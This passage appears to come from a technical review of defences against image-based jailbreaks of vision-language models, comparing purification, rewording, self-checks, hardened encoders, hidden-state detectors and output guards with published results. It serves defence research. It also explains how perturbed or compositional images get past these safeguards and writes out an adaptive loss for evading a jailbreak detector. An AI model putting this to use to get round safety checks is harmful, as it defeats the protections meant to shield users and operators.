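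This attack works only if the protected VLM takes the photo to show the sauce, and a VLM that does so can probably name the sauce when asked. The images that work best for the attacker should therefore also be the easiest for this defence to expose. Zhang and colleagues write that no readable surface carries the request, which is true for a person looking at the photo but overlooks the VLM's own description.

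This is an inference, and none of the studies discussed here tested it with a recovery step and a guard. The nearest evidence comes from attack studies that asked models to describe altered images. LLaVA described the hidden man and bike in the example from *Jailbreak in Pieces*. O-Attack had a success rate of about three-quarters on commercial models, measured by comparing the models' own descriptions with the target, so a successful attack would give a recovery defence useful evidence. But those images had no harmful subject, and some descriptions mixed the cover picture with the target.

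The description could also be too vague. A VLM might write "a bottle on a table" in its one sentence and still give the recipe when the customer asks for it. A direct test would pass the images from *Jailbreak in Pieces* through the defence and count how often the guard blocks those that jailbreak the model. It would also count how often the guard blocks ordinary pictures paired with the same vague questions.

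A developer could also compare the protected VLM's description with one from an unrelated model. If one mentions a sauce bottle and the other a bowl of fruit, the mismatch is a warning sign. An image that fools both encoders wouldn't cause a mismatch, but both descriptions should then mention the hidden subject. Captioning models also disagree about ordinary images, which would cause false alarms, and only an experiment could show how many.

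### Answering from a description alone

The defence that Zhang and colleagues built always gives the VLM the original image in the end. An earlier defence called ECSO sometimes discards it. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, describe the procedure:

1. The VLM answers the user's question about the image as usual.
2. The VLM judges whether its own answer is harmful. If not, the user receives that answer.
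3. If the answer is harmful, the VLM writes a description of the image with the user's question in mind.
4. The VLM answers again from the question and the description, without the image and with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

The language model produces the second answer without the term W·I(image) in the first section's formula, Y = f([W·I(image), T(text)]). It receives only ordinary text vectors, so a perturbation can affect this answer only through the words of the description.

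Gou and colleagues chose this design after testing five VLMs on VLSafe, a collection of 1,110 harmful written requests paired with harmless pictures. Four of the models gave harmless replies only about 20% of the time. When the researchers left out the pictures, which the requests didn't need, all five models gave harmless replies nearly every time.

They then tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on eight categories from MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful subject is mostly in the picture. They left out five other categories because even text-only language models did badly on them. The table gives the share of harmless replies, averaged over the eight categories.

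| What the picture contained | No defence | ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| A generated picture of the subject | 85.0% | 95.4% |
| The subject in writing | 48.1% | 90.3% |
| Both | 48.8% | 86.4% |

The paper prints averages of 31.7% and 32.1% for the undefended model in the last two rows, but its category figures average 48.1% and 48.8%. The corrected averages match the 37.6-point improvement in the paper's abstract.

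The first row starts high partly because the model gives harmless replies when it misunderstands a picture. In one example, it mistook a picture about hacking a bank account for one about an ordinary computer project.

Gou and colleagues say that removing the image is the key to ECSO's success. To test this, they gave the model both the description and the image for its second answer. On VLSafe, the share of harmless replies fell from 91.8% to 85.6%. But LLaVA-1.5 started at about 20% without ECSO, so most of the improvement remained with the image in place. The description, the second attempt or the instruction to be harmless must account for the improvement that remained. Gou and colleagues report a larger drop on MM-SafetyBench, where more of the harmful content is in the image.

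Neither collection contains optimised images, so these results don't measure how well ECSO would work against them. Removing the image might help more against optimised images, because a pixel-space jailbreak depends on unusual image vectors. But the user gets the second answer, written without the image, only if the VLM flags the first one.

In this self-check, LLaVA-1.5 correctly classified more than 95% of 1,000 replies. However, ECSO keeps the image in the input during the check, so a perturbation that makes the model comply with a harmful request might also make it classify its harmful answer as safe. Gou and colleagues found that the check was about as accurate without the image. A developer could therefore remove the image at that stage too, with little loss of accuracy, and the perturbation could not directly affect the result.

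Even an accurate self-check, like an output guard, would probably miss the link in the fixed-sentence attack. The description is another weak point, since the model writes it with the perturbed image in its input. If the perturbation controls the description, the attacker's words could carry over into the second answer as text, though they would then have to work as a text jailbreak.

ECSO has two chances to stop an attack that uses an embedding-matched image. The harmful answer is in plain words, so the self-check may flag it. The description may then identify the hidden subject, and the language model can apply the refusals it learned from text. Gou and colleagues acknowledge that this protection is only as good as those refusals.

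Visual detail is lost when the model answers from a description instead of the image. In one example, the user asks about two elephants, and the model can answer correctly only if the description mentions where each elephant is. ECSO therefore uses a description that fits the question, but a short text can't keep everything in a photo.

This loss barely affects ECSO's benchmark scores, because the self-check rarely flagged an answer to a harmless question. On MMBench, a set of questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly flagged 1.2% of its answers, and its overall accuracy fell from 64.6% to 64.2%. If those flagged questions account for the whole drop, about a third of them went from right to wrong. Refusing to answer them would have lowered accuracy to 63.8%, so answering from descriptions avoided about half of that drop. A defence that discarded every image would have this problem with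 every question.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ECSO. With it, the combined ASR fell only from 89% to 86% on Qwen2.5-VL and rose from 94% to 95% on InternVL3. These figures are weak evidence about how ECSO handles images, because five of the eleven disguises were typed text and ECSO does nothing when there is no image to replace.

### Rewording the question

Some defences for text-only models reword the prompt to disrupt a jailbreak. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes one called SemanticSmooth. It makes several copies of the user's prompt and changes each one while trying to keep its meaning, for example by correcting the spelling, summarising it or translating it. The model responds to every copy, and a judge labels each reply as an answer or a refusal. SemanticSmooth then returns a random reply from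 the larger group.

This makes sense for text attacks. A suffix found by GCG depends on its exact tokens, and a spelling correction changes many of them. A summary can remove the fictional story that a written jailbreak uses as an excuse. Ji and colleagues define the method only for text prompts, so when someone applies it to a VLM, every copy of the question comes with the same image.

Rewording the question shouldn't do much to stop a perturbed image that works with many different requests, as the one from Qi and colleagues did. Voting doesn't solve this either. If each of five copies independently has a 70% chance of producing a harmful answer, at least three answers will be harmful 84% of the time, so a majority vote makes the attack more reliable. If rewording had first lowered the chance to 30%, the vote would lower it further, to 16%. In a compositional attack, the typed question is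 already harmless, and a summary of "How do I make this?" is just as vague.

Zhang and colleagues tested SemanticSmooth on Qwen2.5-VL, using five summaries of each prompt and leaving the image unchanged. The table gives success rates for the image disguises and for the typed code-completion attack.

| Attack | No defence | SemanticSmooth |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 16% | 17% |
| Flowchart | 28% | 22% |
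| Pale lettering | 21% | 20% |
| Partly covered lettering | 27% | 25% |
| Key phrase in the picture | 20% | 10% |
| Grid of questions | 34% | 51% |
| Code completion, typed | 59% | 2% |

Most of the image attacks worked about as well as before. The code-completion attack almost stopped working, because a summary of a program can't be run as a program. The grid attack became more successful. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because the defence asks the model five times, and some wordings succeed where the original failed. All of these images contain legible words, so the results don't directly measure how well the defence would work against a perturbed photo. But they support the expectation that rewording the question does little against an attack carried by the image.

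Recovery and rewording fail on different attacks, so Zhang and colleagues combined them. WildGuard first re-screened the recovered text, and SemanticSmooth handled any request that WildGuard passed. The combination lowered ASR to 30%, below any of the 30 configurations, but over-refusal stayed at about 84%. They tested it with only one guard and one VLM and call it a direction for further work. The combination would have the same weakness as its parts against a perturbed photo, because SemanticSmooth still gives the VLM the original image with every reworded question.

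## Tests of defences that act on the image or on internal states

Recovery and rewording leave the altered pixels in the VLM's input. Other defences change the pixels, the encoder or the language model's hidden vectors, so they could work even when the image contains no words.

### Cleaning the image

A purifier tries to remove a perturbation before the VLM receives the picture. The usual choice is DiffPure, a 2022 method built on a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The purifier first adds noise to the uploaded picture, repeating this step many times:

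new value = √α · (old value) + √(1 − α) · (random noise)

where α is slightly below 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise.

Suppose that pixel values run from −1 to 1, and that the noising steps together scale them to 95% of their original size and add noise with a typical size of 0.32. A perturbation of 16/255 is about 0.12 on this scale, well below the noise. The diffusion model can't recover detail that faint, so it fills in what ordinary photos usually contain. Large shapes, such as a bowl of fruit, survive, but small print might not.

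*BlueSuffix* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines DiffPure with two changes to the text. A language model rewrites the user's request in more detail, and a small GPT-2 model adds a safety reminder as a suffix. The GPT-2 model was rewarded in training whenever GPT-4o judged the VLM's reply harmless. The table gives attack success rates for DiffPure alone and for the full system. ImgJP is another attack that optimises an image. BAP, which PHANTOM also used, combines a perturbed image with a reworded request.

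| Attack and target | No defence | Purifier alone | Full BlueSuffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues' attack, LLaVA-1.5 | 57.5% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Qi and colleagues' attack, MiniGPT-4 | 47.5% | 40.0% | 0% |
| ImgJP, LLaVA-1.5 | 75.0% | 45.0% | 0% |
| ImgJP, MiniGPT-4 | 66.0% | 41.0% | 0% |
| GCG text suffix, LLaVA-1.5 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 0% |
| BAP, LLaVA-1.5 | 61.0% | 32.5% | 4.7% |
| BAP made on LLaVA, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.0% | 2.7% | 0.5% |

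The zeros are results for the whole system. On its own, the purifier stopped only a minority of the successful attacks in the first four rows. It may still have removed the perturbations in the others, because these models comply with many harmful requests even when the image is ordinary. The results don't include how often the models comply with these requests with an ordinary image.

On the RedTeam-2K collection, LLaVA complied with 34% of the original requests when the image was clean and 80% under the BAP attack. With the BlueSuffix defence, it complied with 8% when the image was clean and 7% under BAP. The perturbation therefore probably contributes little to the few attacks that still succeed.

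Zhao and colleagues (a different group from the one that matched embeddings in 2023) also tested the components in combination against BAP.

| Components in use | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| Purifier | 32.5% | 22.8% |
| Rewriting | 22.4% | 18.2% |
| Suffix | 22.6% | 16.7% |
| Rewriting and purifier | 18.2% | 14.9% |
| Suffix and purifier | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Rewriting and suffix | 15.4% | 14.1% |
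| All three | 4.7% | 9.4% |

The purifier's contribution depends on which other components are running. On LLaVA, it lowered the attack success rate by 29 percentage points on its own, by 4 when added to rewriting, and by 11 when added to both text components. Each text component lowered the rate more than the purifier did, but the text in these tests contained a harmful request. In a compositional attack, the text is only "How do I make this?", so the text components might help less.

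In the PHANTOM tests, BAP's success on commercial models seemed more likely to come from the reworded text than from the perturbation. The Gemini results suggest that the perturbation mattered, because the purifier removed nearly all of the attack's success without changing the text. But rewriting the text alone also cut the success rate, to 1.9%, and an ordinary safety prompt cut it to 2.2%. Either the attack needs both the perturbation and the reworded text, or it is so fragile on Gemini that almost any change breaks it.

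He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCon*, used the same kind of purifier but ran it only on suspicious inputs. ReCon works in three steps:

1. CLIP compares the picture and the typed words with a list of unsafe concepts, such as illegal gambling. A small network trained on harmless inputs then checks whether the pattern of similarities looks normal.
2. If it doesn't, ReCon looks up a safe counterpart for each of the three closest concepts, such as gambling regulation, and adds a prefix asking the VLM to answer from that perspective.
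3. The purifier cleans the picture, and the VLM answers.

In its headline result, ReCon lowered attack success on LLaVA-1.6 from 47.94% to 1.78% on MM-SafetyBench. The images in that benchmark show the harmful subject openly or spell it out in words. Their pixels were not optimised, so there was no adversarial perturbation to remove. The prefix alone lowered the rate to 2.41%, and the purifier lowered it by a further 0.63 points.

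He and colleagues tested optimised images separately, using the attack by Qi and colleagues and varying how much each pixel could change. ReCon cut the attack's success rate on LLaVA-1.6 from 66% to 5% at a limit of 16/255, and from 65% to 8% with no limit. But the typed requests were openly harmful, and the researchers attribute much of the result to detecting unsafe concepts in that text. They didn't test the purifier alone on these images.

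ReCon could still help when the subject appears only in the picture. In one printed example, the user asks for steps to perform the activity named in the picture, and ReCon adds a prefix that mentions transgender rights, a concept that must have come from the picture. An image matched to a harmful picture's CLIP embedding might trigger the same lookup, although nobody tested this.

Both papers report small losses in performance on harmless inputs. BlueSuffix lowered the share of ordinary requests that LLaVA answered properly from 81.6% to 78.0%, and the purifier alone lowered it to 78.8%. However, these requests were 500 text tasks, each paired with a harmless picture, so the results are weak evidence about lost visual detail. On MM-Vet, whose questions are about pictures, ReCon lowered LLaVA-1.6's score from 46.2 to 45.4. ReCon skips the purifier for inputs it classifies as harmless, which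 also saves time, since purification takes 5.6 seconds and the initial check about 0.02.

### When the attacker knows the defence

A purifier can look effective because the attacker made the images for a model without one. The perturbation is optimized for the exact input the undefended model receives, so even a crude change to the image may disrupt it. An attacker who knows about the purifier would look for an image that still works after purification.

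Even an attacker who tries this may fail to find a working image when one exists. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest ten. Raising a value from 121 to 122 leaves the rounded value at 120, so the gradient is zero and an ordinary gradient-based search gets stuck. But raising a value from 124 to 126 changes the rounded value from 120 to 130, and some combination of such changes may still fool the model.

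Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this effect "obfuscated gradients" in 2018. They found that seven of nine published defences for image classifiers relied on it, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. They averaged the gradient over many random draws when a defence was random, and computed it using a smooth approximation of any step that had no useful gradient. Diffusion purification poses both problems for an attacker because it is random and has many steps, so a failed standard attack is weak evidence that the defence works.

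Zhao and colleagues tested BlueSuffix against an adaptive attacker assumed to know its every component. They applied the BAP attack again to images and requests that BlueSuffix had already purified, then had BlueSuffix purify the results a second time. Attack success rose only from 4.7% to 5.6%.

This is better than testing on fixed images alone, but it isn't the test that Athalye and colleagues recommend. The attacker started from purified inputs, and the description doesn't indicate that the search computed gradients through the purifier or averaged over its randomness. The second purification could therefore have removed the new perturbation too. He and colleagues report no adaptive attack on ReCon.

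### Comparing answers to altered copies

If a perturbation is fragile, a developer can use that to detect it. JailGuard, a defence from 2023, makes eight altered copies of an input, gets a reply to each, and flags the input if the replies differ too much. For images, the alterations include rotating, blurring and reducing the number of colour levels.

Suppose that each copy independently has a chance p of producing a harmful answer, and that the model refuses otherwise. The chance that eight replies include both answers and refusals is

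1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The check works worst on the most reliable attacks, because nearly every copy produces a harmful answer and the replies agree. The chance that the replies disagree is 99% when each copy has a 50% chance of producing a harmful answer, but falls to 15% when that chance is 98%.

Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) found this failure when they tested JailGuard in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*. On LLaVA-1.6, JailGuard flagged 86% of harmful inputs and 35% of harmless ones. On Qwen2.5-VL, it flagged 64% of harmful inputs and 52% of harmless ones, and its scores ranked harmful inputs above harmless ones slightly less often than chance would.

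Some of the missed attacks weren't dangerous because Qwen refused every copy, but in others it complied every time. One reply began with a long refusal and then gave the harmful answer, so it looked similar to real refusals. False alarms often came from VizWiz, a collection of questions about photos, where rotating a picture can change the right answer. In one case, Qwen read a blurry string of characters differently each time. Hua and colleagues caution that their version of JailGuard may not be optimally configured.

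Partial-perception supervision, presented at ICML in 2025, uses crops of the image to correct an answer instead of blocking the input. A model first answers from part of the image. The VLM then answers from the whole image, with the partial answer in its prompt as guidance. This avoids a problem with majority votes, where answers from crops that leave out something important can outnumber the correct one.

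For the restaurant's assistant, a crop of the altered fruit photo might show only an apple, which would cast doubt on an answer about a sauce bottle. But M-Attack and similar methods optimise over random crops, so every crop might lead to the same wrong answer. A fair test would have to include images made with these methods.

### Hardening the encoder

Cleaning and comparison treat the encoder as fixed. A developer can instead train it to give nearly the same embedding to a picture before and after an attack. Schlarmann and colleagues did this for CLIP in a 2024 paper called Robust CLIP. In the notation used earlier, with I for the original encoder and J for the new one, training minimises

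the largest value of ‖J(x + η) − I(x)‖₂², with every element of η between −ε and ε

At each training step, an attack searches for the perturbation that moves encoder J's embedding furthest from the original encoder I's embedding of the clean picture, and the training then adjusts J to reduce that distance. Because J is trained to match I's embeddings of clean pictures, it can replace I in an existing VLM without any retraining of the other components.

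This training directly opposes the embedding-space attack. Suppose the embeddings of the fruit and the sauce bottle are a distance of 1 apart, and no perturbation within the budget can move the fruit's embedding by more than 0.2. The attacker can then bring the fruit's embedding no closer than 0.8 to the bottle's. In practice, training makes large movements harder to find but doesn't guarantee that none exist.

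The protection also works mainly within the training budget. Schlarmann and colleagues trained encoders at 2/255 and 4/255. Many of the attacks discussed above use 8/255 or 16/255, and the published algorithm for *Jailbreak in Pieces* sets no limit. A small training budget therefore helps mainly against a third party, whose picture has to look normal. A larger training budget usually reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures more, because the encoder has to ignore more fine detail.

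Hardened encoders are easier to evaluate than purifiers. They add no random or rounding step, so an attacker can run the standard white-box attack through them unchanged, and that attack is already adaptive. But they can't stop attacks that use unperturbed images, such as rendered text or the symbols and riddles that Azulay and colleagues tried.

Developers can apply the same kind of training to the language model. Zhao and colleagues tested two such methods, CAT and R2D2, as baselines for BlueSuffix. CAT trains a language model against perturbed input vectors, and R2D2 is another form of adversarial training. The table gives attack success on LLaVA-1.5.

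| Attack | No defence | R2D2 | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues' attack | 57.5% | 17.5% | 5.0% |
| ImgJP | 75.0% | 63.0% | 17.0% |
| BAP | 61.0% | 46.6% | 41.9% |

CAT did far better than the purifier on the two attacks that only optimise an image, perhaps because image vectors are also unusual inputs to the language model. It did worse than the purifier on BAP, which also rewords the request. The paper doesn't report how CAT or R2D2 affected responses to harmless requests.

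### Reading hidden states

Wei and colleagues used LLaVA's hidden vectors to tell refused, jailbroken and harmless requests apart. A detector can use these differences to block a request before the model writes anything.

HiddenDetect (2025) measures how closely the hidden vectors at several layers resemble those associated with words of refusal. Hua and colleagues used labelled examples instead. Their method, Representational Contrastive Scoring, takes the hidden vector at the last position of a middle layer and passes it through a small network that they trained to separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. In the nearest-neighbour version, the score is

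score = (distance to the 50th-nearest harmless example) − (distance to the 50th-nearest harmful example)

Suppose an attack is at a distance of 0.9 from the harmless examples and 0.4 from the harmful ones. Its score is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the detector flags it. A medical scan unlike anything in the training data might be 1.3 from the harmless examples and 1.4 from the harmful ones. Its score is 1.3 − 1.4 = −0.1, so it passes.

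A detector trained only on harmless inputs would probably flag the scan. Hua and colleagues showed this with JailDAM, an earlier detector that inspired the one in ReCon. JailDAM computes an error for each input, which should be high for attacks. The average error was 0.099 for familiar harmless inputs and 0.158 for attacks, but 0.166 for harmless questions about medical pictures. Adding these questions and some text-only instructions to the test lowered the share of alarms that were correct from 95% to 57%.

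ReCon's loss on MM-Vet is small, but it may therefore be larger on unfamiliar kinds of picture. A false alarm still does less damage than a refusal, because the VLM answers anyway, with a prefix and a purified picture.

Hua and colleagues tested their detector on attack types excluded from its training. The Gaussian version in the table below replaces the nearest neighbours with fitted clusters. The figures for both versions are averages over 20 runs at the layer with the highest accuracy.

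| Detector | Harmful flagged, LLaVA-1.6 | Harmless flagged, LLaVA-1.6 | Harmful flagged, Qwen2.5-VL | Harmless flagged, Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour version | 94.1% | 10.1% | 96.1% | 17.8% |
| Gaussian version | 97.2% | 15.2% | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| HiddenDetect | 79.9% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 37.3% |

Both versions beat HiddenDetect, but the false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are attacks. At the best rates in the table, the detector would flag 94 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. Hua and colleagues say a developer can raise the threshold to keep false alarms below 1%, but they don't report how many attacks the detector would then catch. The detector adds only about 4% to 5.5% to the time the VLM takes to process an input.

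The test included 200 inputs with optimised images like those Qi and colleagues made, none of which were in the training data. The results don't show these inputs separately or by perturbation budget, but on LLaVA the nearest-neighbour version missed fewer than 60 harmful inputs on average, so it must have caught at least 140 of the 200. The typed requests in that attack are openly harmful, however, which may have made detection easier.

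Attacks that resemble harmless use are harder to detect. When Hua and colleagues added conversations that start innocently and become harmful over several turns, the detector classified only 11% of them correctly. Its performance improved sharply after training on five to ten examples. This helps developers who have already found an attack, but an unfamiliar one may still get through.

Hua and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attack. An attacker with white-box access could search for an image that both produces a harmful reply and keeps the detector's score low:

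loss = −log p(y | x + η, q) + λ · score

where λ sets how much the search cares about avoiding detection. The detector is itself a small network followed by distances, so the attacker can compute gradients through most of it. Whether one image can satisfy both aims is an open question. If the model can't comply without its hidden vectors moving towards those of known jailbreaks, the attack will fail. If the detector relies on incidental features of its training examples, the attack may succeed easily.

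### Steering the reply

Hidden vectors can also be a place to intervene. When Wei and colleagues removed the shift that pictures caused towards jailbroken requests, LLaVA refused more often. Wang and colleagues built a similar defence, known as ASTRA, in *Steering Away from Harm*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025. They hid parts of adversarial images to find which parts contributed most to a jailbreak, and used those parts to compute a harmful direction v. In simplified form, the defence changes each hidden vector h to

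h′ = h − α · max(0, (h − h₀) · v) · v

where h₀ is a typical hidden vector, v has length 1 and α sets the strength. If an attack moves h by 2 along v and α is 1, the defence subtracts 2v. If a harmless input moves it by −0.5, the maximum is 0 and nothing changes. That is how steering can spare most harmless requests.

He et al. object that ASTRA applies the same fixed directions to very different kinds of harm. An attacker could also look for an image that makes the model comply by moving h in some other direction, so tests on images like those used to compute v would not be enough to establish how well ASTRA resists attacks.

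Two related defences act on the probabilities of the next token instead. CoCA runs the model with and without a written safety rule, then amplifies the rule's effect on those probabilities. Immune uses a separate reward model to favour safer continuations. He and colleagues compared CoCA and Immune with ReCon and AdaShield, which adds a warning to the prompt. The table gives attack success on LLaVA-1.6 for Qi and colleagues' attack, followed by each defence's MM-Vet score.

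| Defence | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | No limit | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 64% | 62% | 65% | 46.2 |
| AdaShield | 35% | 40% | 34% | 40% | 40.9 |
| CoCA | 45% | 46% | 48% | 50% | 44.3 |
| Immune | 13% | 15% | 15% | 16% | 46.7 |
| ReCon | 5% | 6% | 7% | 8% | 45.4 |

CoCA may be weak because the image leads the model to ignore the safety rule, so the rule has little effect on the output for CoCA to amplify. Immune doesn't depend on how the VLM reacts to the rule. The MM-Vet test used only 100 questions, so differences of a point or less mean little.

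Changing the perturbation budget hardly affects the results for the undefended model. Either the attack already has its full effect at 16/255, or many of these requests would succeed with any image. The table has no row for clean images, so readers can't distinguish between these explanations or tell how much of each defence's success comes from countering the perturbation.

### Guards on the output

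An output guard can catch a harmful reply regardless of what was in the input. If the guard takes only text, an image perturbation can't affect it directly, so the attacker would have to make the VLM write the harmful content in a form the guard misses, such as a code.

In the tests above, Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful when GPT-4o judged the reply harmful, and He and colleagues used a public harm classifier. A company that ran either judge on every reply would block every attack that judge had counted as successful. It would also block harmless replies that the judge wrongly flagged, at a rate neither paper reports, and pay for an extra model call per reply.

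An output guard can only block content that looks harmful. Suppose a diner with a nut allergy photographs an ingredients label that someone has altered, and the restaurant's assistant replies that the dish contains no nuts. The reply is dangerous but plausible, and a guard that reads only the text cannot detect that it's false. The same is true when O-Attack makes a model describe a toy fire engine as geese, or when an altered picture leads a content moderator to call an unsafe image safe.

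A guard that also receives the image could check the description against it, but an adversarial image that transfers between encoders may mislead the guard too. Catching a false description depends on removing the perturbation, making the encoder robust to it, or finding another view of the image that gives a different answer.
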